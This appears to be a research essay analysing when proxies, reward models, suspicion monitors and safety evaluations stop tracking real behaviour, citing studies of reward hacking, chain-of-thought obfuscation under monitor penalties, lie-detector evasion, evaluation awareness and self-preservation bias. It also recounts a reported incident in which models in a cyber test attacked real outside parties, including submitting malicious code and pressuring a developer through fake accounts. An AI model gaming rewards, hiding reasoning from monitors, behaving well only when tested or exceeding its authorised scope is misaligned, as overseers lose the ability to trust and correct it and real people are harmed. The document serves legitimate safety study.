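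A large Δ guarantees only that small changes to the last layer wouldn't reverse the judgement, which could still be wrong. If Δ is large when a reward model misjudges flattery, for example, the error would pass through almost unreduced.

On the summarizing task with Pythia 1B, the reward model's accuracy on the trained model's answers fell towards 50 per cent under ordinary training, while the gold reward dropped well below its peak. The score was becoming uninformative across answers, so it was weakening as a proxy rather than reversing, but training to raise it still lowered quality.

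### Checking the correlation before training

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tried to judge a reward before training on it. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan alignment experiments. A weaker model provided the reward, and a stronger one served as the expert. Before training, they had the weaker and stronger models grade the same answers. They then calculated the correlation between the two sets of advantages for each prompt and averaged it over prompts.

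If training changes each answer's probability in proportion to its advantage under the proxy, the expert's average grade should rise when those advantages correlate positively with the advantages under the expert's grades. About a thousand graded answers are enough to measure this correlation reliably.

The test was useful for choosing between rewards built in similar ways, since the ones with a higher correlation usually led to better results. It was less reliable for predicting whether training would help. The correlation fell during training, and it fell faster for rewards that were easier to exploit. In some later rounds, training lowered the expert's grades even though the correlation across answers was sometimes still positive.

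This may seem to contradict the earlier result that quality rises for as long as reward and quality have a positive covariance. But an average correlation gives every prompt the same weight, while the change in quality depends on how widely the grades vary. Suppose there are two prompts, with these invented figures:

| | Correlation | Product of the standard deviations | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
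| First prompt | +0.6 | 1 | +0.6 |
| Second prompt | −0.2 | 10 | −2.0 |
| Average | +0.2 | | −0.7 |

The average correlation is positive, but training lowers average quality. Counting how often the reward model is right has the same weakness, because a few large mistakes can outweigh many small successes. Real training also departs from the simple formula, since changing the probability of one answer affects the probability of others. I would still run the test, but I would also check the average covariance and repeat the test during training.

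Richer feedback also made the reward harder to exploit. When Ye and Benton trained the story-writing reward only on the expert's numerical grades, the expert began to rate the stories lower within 200 steps in every round. A reward trained on the expert's full written assessments lasted much longer. They ran each method only once or twice, and the expert was a language model.

### A reward that paid for good habits

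Rewards computed by fixed rules can fail in much the same way as learned ones. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes training a model to answer questions by searching for information. The reward added points for correctness and for using words from the retrieved passages, and subtracted points for too many searches, repeated searches and badly formed commands.

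| Training step | Training reward | Correct answers on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | Rising | About 26.8% |
| 1,000 | About 0.50 | About 19.9% |
| 1,302 | Collapse | Bad |

At step 1,000, the model was grounding about 88 per cent of its answers in the retrieved text and making about one search per question. These looked like signs of careful research, but it was getting fewer answers right. When the run collapsed, Verma doubled the maximum length, suspecting that answers were being cut off, but the collapse recurred at step 1,416.

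According to Verma, the problem was that the model could earn points for good habits whether or not its answer was correct. The fix was to multiply the four habit measures by a factor that rises from zero for a completely wrong answer to 0.73 for a completely correct one, so that a wrong answer earns nothing for looking well researched. But if nearly every answer is wrong, the factor is almost always close to zero and the model gets very little guidance on its habits.

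The fall from 26.8 to 19.9 per cent looks like a reversal of effect, but it comes from a single run, and unstable training could also have caused it. The log doesn't show whether higher-scoring answers were more often wrong, so it can't establish a reversal across answers.

### Reward errors that help

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that some disagreements between the reward and the target do no harm and a few speed up learning. Errors on answers that the model almost never gives make little difference early in training, and scoring an already below-average answer too low usually matters little too.

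The helpful errors involve mediocre answers. In a simple model of training, the push towards an answer is its probability multiplied by its advantage, so a common, fairly good answer can get a much larger push than a rare, excellent one. The table combines rewards from one of their simulations with invented starting probabilities.

| Answer | Starting probability | True reward | Push under the true reward | Push if the mediocre answer gets −1 |
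|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1% | 1 | 0.014 | 0.020 |
| Mediocre | 30% | 0.8 | 0.372 | −0.006 |
| Bad | 69% | −1 | −0.386 | −0.014 |

Under the true reward, the model moves towards the mediocre answer about 26 times as fast as towards the excellent one, and can then get stuck there for a very long time. Wrongly scoring the mediocre answer as bad prevents this. In an experiment with real prompts, Qwen3-1.7B had to satisfy two conditions at once. When one condition was much easier, giving half marks for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding it only for meeting both taught it both.

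These results also cast doubt on the usual practice of choosing the reward model that most often ranks pairs of answers correctly. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models and compared each reward model's accuracy with the improvement it produced. The correlation was below 0.4 and in some settings negative. Ignoring errors that are harmless according to their theory usually raised the correlation, but not above 0.4.

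Each data point here is a reward model, not an answer. A negative correlation would therefore be a reversal across reward models, with more accurate ones tending to produce worse language models. But with only 13 reward models, a correlation of −0.2 or −0.3 could easily arise by chance, so the evidence that the relationship is weak is much better than the evidence that it reverses.

### Human approval as the proxy

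All these experiments measured quality with a model or a fixed rule. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up doesn't capture a further gap, between what people approve of and what they really want. Even if a reward model predicted approval perfectly, training on its scores could produce outputs that people approve of but don't really want.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by training models with rewards based on human preferences and asking people with limited time to judge the answers. The tasks were programming problems and questions about long texts, all with known correct results. Training made the answers more convincing but not correct more often. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1 per cent on the questions and 18.3 per cent on the programming problems.

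Approval had therefore become a weaker sign of correctness, but not necessarily a sign of error. In an invented example, half the answers are right both before and after training.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that people approve | 80% | 85% |
| Wrong answers that people approve | 40% | 65% |
| Approved answers that are right | 67% | 57% |
| Rejected answers that are right | 25% | 30% |

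Approval rises from 60 to 75 per cent with no gain in correctness, but an approved answer is still more likely to be right than a rejected one. The relationship would reverse across answers only if evaluators approved wrong answers more often than right ones. Even without a reversal, the evaluators are worse off because they now accept more wrong answers than before.

The best-known case in a public product is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later because it flattered users, validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added, among other changes, a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together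 they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI's tests before release had mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update because of the other results.

OpenAI later judged that a change meant to please users had made the product worse for them, so by its account this was a reversal of effect. It resembles the fault in Bing's search results that raised queries and revenue, except that here the misleading measure was used in training as well as testing. OpenAI published no figures for the loss of quality, and because it had made several changes at once, we can't tell how much of the harm came from the ratings. We also don't know whether the answers that got a thumbs-up were worse on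 average than the others. They may still have been better, with flattery raising the ratings of good and bad answers alike.

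## When does a low suspicion score become a sign of misbehaviour?

A developer who finds that a model is exploiting its reward can add a monitor that scores how suspicious the model's behaviour is. The developer can use the scores only to see how much cheating remains, or can subtract them from the reward to discourage suspicious behaviour. In the second case, training optimises the model for low suspicion scores as well as high reward.

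### Flag rates

The developer usually flags any attempt whose suspicion score is above some threshold. Suppose that a model makes 1,000 attempts at various tasks and cheats on 300 of them. The monitor flags 80 per cent of the cheating attempts and 5 per cent of the honest ones. The developer then trains the model against the monitor. The flag rate on cheating attempts falls to 1 per cent, and nothing else changes. (These numbers are invented.)

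| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Flags on cheating attempts | 240 of 300 (80%) | 3 of 300 (1%) |
| Flags on honest attempts | 35 of 700 (5%) | 35 of 700 (5%) |
| Cheating among flagged attempts | 240 of 275 (87%) | 3 of 38 (8%) |
| Cheating among unflagged attempts | 60 of 725 (8%) | 297 of 962 (31%) |

Before training, a flag meant that the model had very probably cheated. After training, the model is much less likely to have cheated on a flagged attempt than on an unflagged one.

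Let t be the flag rate on cheating attempts and f the flag rate on honest ones, and let the odds be the number of cheating attempts for every honest one. Then

odds among flagged attempts = (t / f) × odds among all attempts

odds among unflagged attempts = ((1 − t) / (1 − f)) × odds among all attempts.

If a monitor flags bad attempts at a higher rate (t) than good ones (f), a flag raises the odds of cheating and the absence of a flag lowers them. The monitor reverses exactly when t falls below f, so that a flag lowers the odds and its absence raises them, however common cheating is.

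This condition is hard to meet. If t had fallen from 80 to 20 per cent, the monitor would miss most of the cheating. But 63 per cent of flagged attempts would be cheating, compared with 27 per cent of unflagged ones, so the monitor would have weakened without reversing. Monitors with few false alarms are especially hard to reverse. A monitor that flags one in 1,000 honest attempts reverses only if it catches fewer than one in 1,000 cheating attempts.

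Most unflagged attempts can also be bad without any reversal. Suppose the monitor stays as good as it was before training, but the model starts cheating on 90 per cent of its attempts. Then 65 per cent of unflagged attempts are cheating, compared with 99 per cent of flagged ones. A low score is much less reassuring than it used to be, but it is still a better sign than a high one.

In the table, the number of flags falls from 275 to 38, while an entirely honest model would have set off about 50 false alarms. Whenever t is below f, there are fewer flags in total than honest behaviour would produce, so a developer who knows the false-alarm rate might notice the shortfall. But the fall looks like a success, and the shortfall would be easy to miss because chance alone often moves a count of 50 by about seven in either direction, and training may also have lowered the false-alarm rate.

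### Penalizing suspicious reasoning

In March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI published *Monitoring reasoning models for misbehavior and the risks of promoting obfuscation*. Their monitor checked the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, for plans to hack the reward. According to *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025), Baker and colleagues added a penalty for such plans to the reward, and used the true record of which attempts were cheating only to evaluate the results. The model's reasoning changed and stopped triggering the monitor. In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, Zhou and Tao (2026) draw the lesson that such a penalty can remove the visible evidence faster than it removes the behaviour.

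In the terms used above, t fell, so an unflagged attempt is less reassuring than before. It becomes a sign of misbehaviour only if t falls below f.

Baker also co-wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) with researchers from several companies and institutes. The paper calls the opportunity to monitor models' reasoning useful but possibly fragile, and advises developers of leading models to consider how their decisions affect that opportunity. OpenAI's policy is to avoid grading chains of thought during reinforcement learning.

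The company has broken that policy by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* explains that, in some of OpenAI's training, the language models that graded attempts could see the chain of thought. OpenAI found no clear sign that this had made the reasoning less useful to monitors, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood, an AI safety organisation, mostly agreed with the analysis and noted that Anthropic has made the same mistake. This is mildly reassuring about small lapses. It is weaker evidence about deliberate penalties, because a grader that happens to see the reasoning need not reward the model for looking innocent.

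### Near-zero scores with and without heavy cheating

Zhou and Tao trained a model with 8 billion parameters on short programming problems, rewarding it mainly for passing one test that it could see. They counted an answer as cheating if it passed that test but failed at least one hidden test.

They built four monitors. One was a probe, a simple classifier that checks the model's activations for signs of cheating. Two others measured how early in its reasoning the model had settled on its final answer, because the usual way of cheating on these problems is available from the start. One of these checked at five points in the reasoning, and the other only once, a quarter of the way through. The fourth was a language model that judged how suspicious the answer looked.

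Zhou and Tao first tested the four monitors on 256 answers saved from an earlier training run. Given one cheating answer and one honest answer, each of the first three monitors scored the cheating answer as more suspicious between 73 and 78 per cent of the time. The fourth did no better than guessing, so they dropped it. They then trained three models against each remaining monitor, changing only the random seed, and examined 128 answers from each model at the end of training.

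| Monitor used in training | Cheating answers, by training run | That monitor's typical score at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None (one run) | 98% | (not applicable) |
| Probe | 95%, 97%, 96% | Almost exactly 0 in all three |
| Five-point check | 16%, 94%, 88% | Median of 0 in all three |
| One-point check | 93%, 13%, 9% | Median of 0 in all three |

On either reasoning check, a model with a median score of zero could have cheated on about one answer in ten or on almost all of them. Only the hidden tests, which checked behaviour independently, distinguished the two kinds of model. The five-point check still gave high scores to heavily cheating models that had not trained against it. When Zhou and Tao applied it to the models trained with the probe or with no monitor, the median was 1, the most suspicious score possible.

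The average scores come closer to a reversal. With the one-point check, the worst model, which cheated on 93 per cent of its answers, had the lowest mean suspicion score, at 0.020. The other two had means of 0.127 and 0.154. But if the mean score were unrelated to cheating, the worst of three models would still have the lowest mean a third of the time. With the five-point check, all three means lay between 0.014 and 0.019, too close together to support a conclusion. These are also averages over whole models, so they don't show whether a given model's lower-scoring answers were more likely to be cheating.

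Three runs are enough to prove the main claim, that both outcomes can occur with the same reading, but too few to estimate how often each occurs or to decide which check is better. Even if all three runs with one check had avoided heavy cheating and all three with the other had not, a split that lopsided would arise by chance one time in ten. Zhou and Tao also discarded and repeated one run with the one-point check, because the first attempt had collapsed into answers that failed even the visible test.

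Even in the better runs, the models cheated on 9 to 16 per cent of answers, and they might have cheated more if training had continued. In these runs, 70 to 79 per cent of the answers that passed the visible test also passed the hidden ones, compared with at most 3.4 per cent in the runs with heavy cheating.

Some features of the training made low suspicion scores likely whatever the model was doing. The penalty applied only to answers that scored above the average for their prompt, so it kept pushing scores down however low they already were. The KL penalty was also very weak, and earlier work had found that cheating was common in that setting.

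### A monitor read at the wrong place

The probe had the best result in the offline test, yet all three models trained with it cheated almost all the time. Zhou and Tao read the probe at the end of the model's code in the offline test, but during training the software read it after adding a fixed question and answer about whether the model had been truthful. The score at that position was about one billionth from the first recorded step onward, before the model could have learned anything from it.

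The training was therefore close to training with no monitor. This was an ordinary distribution shift, because the developers tested the probe in one place and used it in another. The score carried no information from the start, so the proxy had not reversed or been weakened by optimization. We can't tell from the three runs whether a probe read at the right place would have controlled the cheating.

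They do show that a suspicion score can be low because the instrument is broken, rather than because the model has changed its behaviour. A developer who saw only the near-zero scores could not tell this from a success.

In Zhou and Tao's results, no model trained with a monitor cheated more than the model trained without one. The results therefore give no sign of a reversal of effect, in which penalizing suspicion would increase misbehaviour. The harm would come later, from people trusting the low score.

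### Training that produced honest models

Cundy and Gleave studied when training with a lie detector leads to honesty. They built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with background facts, a truthful answer and an answer that contradicted the facts. They trained their detector, a simple classifier of a model's activations, on 5 per cent of the examples. They simulated human labellers who prefer lies unless the detector catches them. An undetected lie scored 2 points, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1.

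If the detector catches a share t of lies at random, the average lie is worth

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t,

which is less than the 1 point for honesty once t is above a third. Depending on its threshold, their detector caught between about 35 per cent and nearly all of the lies in the original data, so by this reckoning nearly every model should have become honest.

| Training method | Lies the detector caught in the original data | Lies in the trained model's answers |
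|---|---|---|
| Learning from scores on its own answers | 95% | 8% |
| Learning from scores on its own answers | 57% | 93% |
| Learning from fixed pairs of answers | 82% | 15% |

When models learned from scores on their own answers, they became overwhelmingly deceptive if the detector caught less than about 70 per cent of lies. A detector that missed lies at random would break even at about half that rate, which suggests that the lies a model learns to tell are not a random sample of those in the original data. Above about 90 per cent, the models became honest. With a detector that caught around 70 per cent, a stronger KL penalty also reduced lying towards zero. Models that instead learned from fixed pairs lied less than 25 per cent of the time with any realistic detector.

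Even in the most deceptive models, a low score did not clearly become a sign of lying. In the model that lied in 93 per cent of its answers, almost all the lies scored below the threshold used in training. But many still scored well above truthful answers, so a lower threshold would have caught them, though with more false alarms.

A monitor can reverse at one threshold and work well at another. Suppose every lie scores 0.4, while 95 per cent of truthful answers score 0.1 and the other 5 per cent score 0.9. A threshold of 0.5 flags 5 per cent of truthful answers and no lies. A threshold of 0.3 flags the same truthful answers and every lie. So a reversal in the flags doesn't prove that the score has become useless, and the developer may only need to move the threshold.

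It is hard to tell whether the flags reversed in Cundy and Gleave's model. At settings near the one used in training, the detector flagged only about one truthful answer in 1,000. For the flags to have reversed, it would have had to flag lies even less often, and a comparison on 100 questions is too small to measure rates that low.

### Why accuracy before training is a poor guide

The gap between a third and 70 per cent fits an experiment in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026). They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on programming problems in which it could cheat by tampering with the tests, and ran each setting ten times. Most runs still ended in cheating when an ordinary probe or language-model judge penalized suspicious answers.

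They compared these with artificial monitors, made by randomly flipping some of the true labels. Artificial monitors with 70 or 90 per cent accuracy matched or outperformed real ones that had been at least as accurate before training. The model can learn from a monitor's consistent mistakes but not from random ones, and offline accuracy counts both kinds equally.

Four language-model judges also had similar accuracy before training, but training against them gave different results. Models trained against the judge GLM 5.1 solved 19.4 per cent of the test problems, compared with 12.7 per cent for those trained against Qwen3 235B. In three of the runs with Qwen3 235B, its accuracy fell by 43 per cent during training. The accuracy of three other judges, not used in training, fell by 30 to 34 per cent on the same models. A second, similar monitor is therefore a weaker check than it seems, because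 its errors may overlap with those of the first.

Wong and colleagues then tried to improve their results in two other settings by lowering the threshold, choosing easier tasks and using a more capable judge. In a medical chat, where the model could earn reward by agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis, these changes reduced such answers to the rate of a model trained without the loophole, with no loss of performance. In a biography-writing task, where the model could earn reward by inventing facts, they stopped the inventions completely. An improved probe worked well in the medical chat but helped only slightly with the biographies.

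A monitor's score can even serve as the main reward. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, trained a model to correct or withdraw its own false claims, and rewarded it using probes on the activations of a frozen copy of the original model. The complete system made 58 per cent fewer false claims than the original. Most of that reduction came from inserting corrections while the model was writing, and training alone reduced false claims by only 10 per cent. After training, the probes picked out good corrections about as well from the trained model's activations as from the original's, so the score remained a useful guide even though the model had been trained to raise it.

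### When two rewards conflict

Baker's training setup rewarded successful cheating but penalized reasoning that revealed it. Prasad's rewarded corrections and had no opposing reward for false claims. *Aligned, orthogonal or in-conflict* (Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues, 2026) examines when it is safe to train on a chain of thought. It distinguishes rewards for reasoning that agree with the reward for outcomes from those that are unrelated to it and those that conflict with it. When the two conflict, according to Zhou and Tao's summary, training can preserve the unwanted behaviour while suppressing any discussion of it.

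Suppose a model earns 1 point for cheating on a programming task and loses half a point if its reasoning mentions cheating. It earns 0.5 points if it cheats openly and 1 point if it cheats without mentioning it. If the developer adds hidden tests so that cheating earns nothing, the penalty on the reasoning stays the same, but the outcome reward no longer encourages the behaviour that the penalty is supposed to prevent.

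Making honest work earn more reward should help for the same reason. When Wong and colleagues mixed easier problems into the programming task, 60 per cent of the unmonitored runs ended in cheating, compared with all of them on the harder problems alone.

Conflict doesn't guarantee failure, however. In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, an undetected lie always earned a higher reward than the truth, yet training with a good enough detector still produced honest models. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) found both honest and evasive outcomes across a wide range of settings. According to Zhou and Tao, the outcome depended jointly on detector strength, the KL penalty and optimization pressure, and honesty appeared when the KL and detector penalties were both high enough.

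I would treat a conflict between the two rewards as the best available warning sign, and remove the conflict where possible before relying on a monitor to outweigh it. There is good evidence that training can make a monitor miss much more bad behaviour, but only thin evidence that it can make the monitor flag bad behaviour at a lower rate than good behaviour. The clearest hint of this reversal is the ordering of three models.

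### Trends in monitorability

The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as how well we can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) found that leading models were generally but not perfectly monitorable, and that monitoring their reasoning worked better than monitoring their actions alone.

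*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reports that in AISI's tests of leading models before release, many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. If monitors catch less as a result, a low suspicion score will become less reassuring, even where nobody has trained a model against a monitor.

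## Can a good safety test result become a warning?

Unlike a monitor, which scores what a model is doing, a safety evaluation is meant to predict what the model will do. If the model breaks few rules in testing, the developer may treat that as a reason to release it.

People often run together three different complaints about such counts:

- The test overstates safety, because the model breaks rules more often in use than in the test.
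- The test has stopped distinguishing between models, because safe and unsafe ones get the same result.
- Better results go with worse conduct in use.

Only the last is a reversal across cases, with each model as one case.

Suppose a model recognizes the test in a share a of its test runs. It breaks the rule at a rate w in those runs and at a rate v in the others, and v is also its rate in use. Then

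rate in the test = (1 − a)v + aw.

In the table, w is zero, so a model that recognizes the test always behaves. The numbers are invented.

| Model | Rate in use | Test that each model recognizes half the time | Test that each model always recognizes | Test that worse models recognize more often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4% | 2% | 0% | 3% |
| Q | 8% | 4% | 0% | 2% |
| R | 12% | 6% | 0% | 1% |

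The first test makes every model look twice as safe as it is, but a developer who picked the model with the best result would still pick P. The second gives no basis for choosing. In the third, P, Q and R recognize the test in 25, 75 and 92 per cent of runs, and the worst model gets the best result. So a reversal happens only if the worse models recognize the test more often, by enough to outweigh their higher rate of misconduct.

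Each complaint needs different evidence. The first needs only one model, with its conduct measured in comparable situations in testing and in use. The second needs several models with the same test result, plus some other sign that they differ. The third needs both a test result and a measure of conduct in use for each of several models. Even if test results had nothing to do with conduct, ranking three models by conduct would exactly reverse their ranking by test result one time in six. With five models, this would happen one time in 120.

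### When every model passes

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI tests whether a model would sabotage safety research. The model works as a research assistant in a simulated AI company, and the testers watch what it does.

In a later round, AISI found no unprompted sabotage by any model. A second test measured how often a model continued sabotage already under way. Among Anthropic's models, Claude Mythos Preview did so in 7 per cent of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4 per cent, Opus 4.6 in 3 per cent and Opus 4.7 never. The second test revealed differences between these models that the first did not, which is the kind of evidence required to support the second complaint. It doesn't show that the first test was wrong. Perhaps none of these models would start sabotage in use either, and they differ only in whether they would continue it.

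### How often models recognize tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers look for it in the model's written reasoning, in its answers when they ask what is going on, and in its activations. The results depend heavily on where they look and what they count.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend, rather than how capable it is. This is a fairly low bar for awareness of testing, since a model can consider the possibility and then dismiss it.

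Anthropic's own figure for the model measures something else. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that an investigator with tools for reading the model's activations reviewed each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. In 43 per cent of transcripts the score was 6 or more, which meant that the readings connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. The figures for three earlier models were 36 per cent (Opus 5.5), 35 per cent (Mythos 5.1) and 32 per cent (Opus 5). Cheema objects that Anthropic's system card, the report it publishes with a new model, gives little or no indication of how these choices changed. The 43 per cent could consist mainly of choices that made the model look safer, or less safe, or some of each.

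In December 2026, OpenAI also acknowledged that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), which gives no rates. A model that notices a test may give the answers its evaluators expect, so OpenAI also monitors models during training and internal use, and runs automated auditors that look for misbehaviour.

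Other figures come from Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, who placed eight models in simulated hacking challenges.

| Model | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2, pre-release (AISI) | Considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation | 96% |
| Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic) | Activations connected awareness of a test to a choice | 43% |
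| Mythos 5 (Järviniemi and colleagues) | Reasoning raised the possibility of an alignment evaluation | 2% |
| Mythos 5 (Järviniemi and colleagues) | Named alignment as a purpose of the test when asked afterwards | 45% |
| GPT-6 Astra (Järviniemi and colleagues) | Reasoning stated that the results of its actions were fabricated | 89% |

The two figures for Mythos 5 come from the same challenges. A reader of its reasoning alone would have concluded that it hardly ever suspected an alignment test, but it could often identify one when asked. The question itself may have prompted some of those answers.

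These rates alone don't show how misleading a test is, because a model that was equally suspicious in real work would behave the same way there. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that 0.76 per cent of its internal traffic showed signs that a model thought it was in a simulation. That is far below the 89 per cent for GPT-6 Astra in testing, though the two measurements are not directly comparable.

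### Awareness can push either way

The usual worry is that w is smaller than v, meaning that a model behaves better when it recognizes a test. Peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tested this with a honeypot, a task with a planted opportunity to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, cheated in 34 per cent of runs. Adding one line that identified the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour lowered the rate to 7 per cent. The same line lowered the previous version's rate only slightly, from 57 to 53 per cent for Fable 5.1.

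On a larger set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 per cent of the time and the next best model, Opus 5.5, about 30 per cent. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws that nobody had planted. Peralice's impression is that Fable 5.2 lies, overclaims and exploits weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5. If so, the honeypots exaggerate the difference between the two models but don't reverse their order. Peralice did this work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

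Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) classified the suspicions that Qwen3-32B, an open model, voiced in its reasoning that risky requests were tests. Sometimes it thought a request tested its ability to follow instructions, and sometimes it thought the request tested its limits. It complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often in the first case. To check that the interpretation caused the difference, they inserted one interpretation or the other at the start of the model's reasoning, and 10 of the 11 insertions changed compliance in the expected direction.

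The best comparison of test results with behavior in real use found that the tests underestimated how well agents behave. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how OpenAI's agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, in tests and when facing similar decisions in real use. All six models they studied did better in real use, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated a mistaken belief about the test's purpose. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the true objective substantially raised its success, and telling it a false one lowered it.

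The first complaint gets the direction of the error wrong for these tests, which understated safety. But if the gap between tests and use varies between models, the tests can still rank them wrongly. In an invented example, one model handles 90 per cent of such decisions well in use but only 60 per cent in tests, because it misunderstands the tests, while another manages 80 per cent in use and 75 per cent in tests. The tests would favour the second model, which is worse in use. Checking for this would require comparing the order of the six models in both settings, because the direction of the average gap doesn't show whether the order changes.

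### Suppressing awareness inside a model

Telling a model that it is being tested changes the prompt as well as the model's beliefs, so researchers also intervene on its activations. In activation steering, they record the model's activations on tests and on ordinary requests, compute the average difference between the two, and add or subtract that difference while the model works. If the model behaves worse when researchers suppress its awareness of being tested, its good behavior seems to have depended on that awareness.

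Several experiments have found that models can behave more safely when they are aware of being tested. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about work at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, Hobbhahn (2025) reports that removing this awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced such behaviour. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that when Abdelnabi and Salem steered awareness, the size and even the direction of the effect on safety varied between models.

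*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result, from a test that doesn't involve asking models about their motives. Each model sees performance figures for an AI system and a slightly better replacement, and recommends whether to switch. It plays the current system in one version and the replacement in the other. If it recommends keeping the current system in the first role and replacing it in the second, its role has determined the recommendation, because the figures are identical. Most of the 23 models did this in more than 40 per cent of scenarios, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did it in 3.5 per cent. Self-preservation did not rise when the researchers suppressed awareness of testing.

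*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention* (November 2026) makes all such experiments harder to interpret. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues identified individual neurons that were unusually active or unusually quiet in sentences where a model's reasoning mentioned a test, then held 5,000 of them at their usual level from other sentences. Across several models and benchmarks, between 12.6 and 51.8 per cent of answers mentioned testing before the intervention, and at most 1.4 per cent did afterwards. Doing the same to randomly chosen neurons had little effect.

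In QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, the intervention also reduced refusals of harmful requests. Refusals fell even in answers that had never mentioned a test, and mentions of a test explained only 4 to 10 per cent of the drop, so the model was probably not refusing only because it thought someone was checking. Many of the neurons contributed directly to refusal. When Feng and colleagues left that contribution in place and suppressed the rest, awareness of being tested stayed low and about half of the lost refusals came back.

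For example, if refusals fell by 20 percentage points, about 10 points would come from damage to refusal itself and 1 or 2 from the missing text about tests. The other 8 or 9 might reflect awareness that the model doesn't put into words, or further overlap. This is another example of the side path in the surrogate paradox.

The confound casts more doubt on results where safety declined than on results where it didn't. If suppressing awareness also tends to damage safe behaviour directly, experiments will exaggerate how much that behaviour depends on awareness. The self-preservation result goes against this bias, so it is somewhat more convincing, although refusing a request and recommending an upgrade may rely on different parts of a model.

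Intervention can work where researchers know the right answer. Feng and colleagues report that Hua and others trained a model to behave differently in tests and in use. Steering the model away from the idea of a test made it act as it did in use, even when the prompt still contained a clue that it was being tested. The difference they had trained into it was harmless and concerned its use of type hints (notes on the kind of data a program expects) when writing code.

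### The July 2026 incident

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers during a test of models' hacking abilities. The *Incident Report* explains that AISI deliberately runs such tests under permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off. The models had to find data hidden in a simulated network, but some had targeted real people and organizations instead.

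In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project run by a developer who had nothing to do with the test. It then used fake accounts to press the developer to accept it. The developer never did, and AISI found no real harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organizations in 9 of the model's 43 runs.

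Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. To find out how much this mattered, Järviniemi and colleagues took its progress summary from just before the attack and inserted up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the developer was real and unconnected to the test. They then let the model continue in a simulation, and separately asked it about the situation. With about four additions, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

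The model's result on a safety test that relied on such questions would have gone from bad to good while its behavior stayed the same. Most of the other models tested also often attacked in situations where they said attacking would cause harm.

The researchers then built 100 simulated challenges and measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it did not go ahead |
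|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

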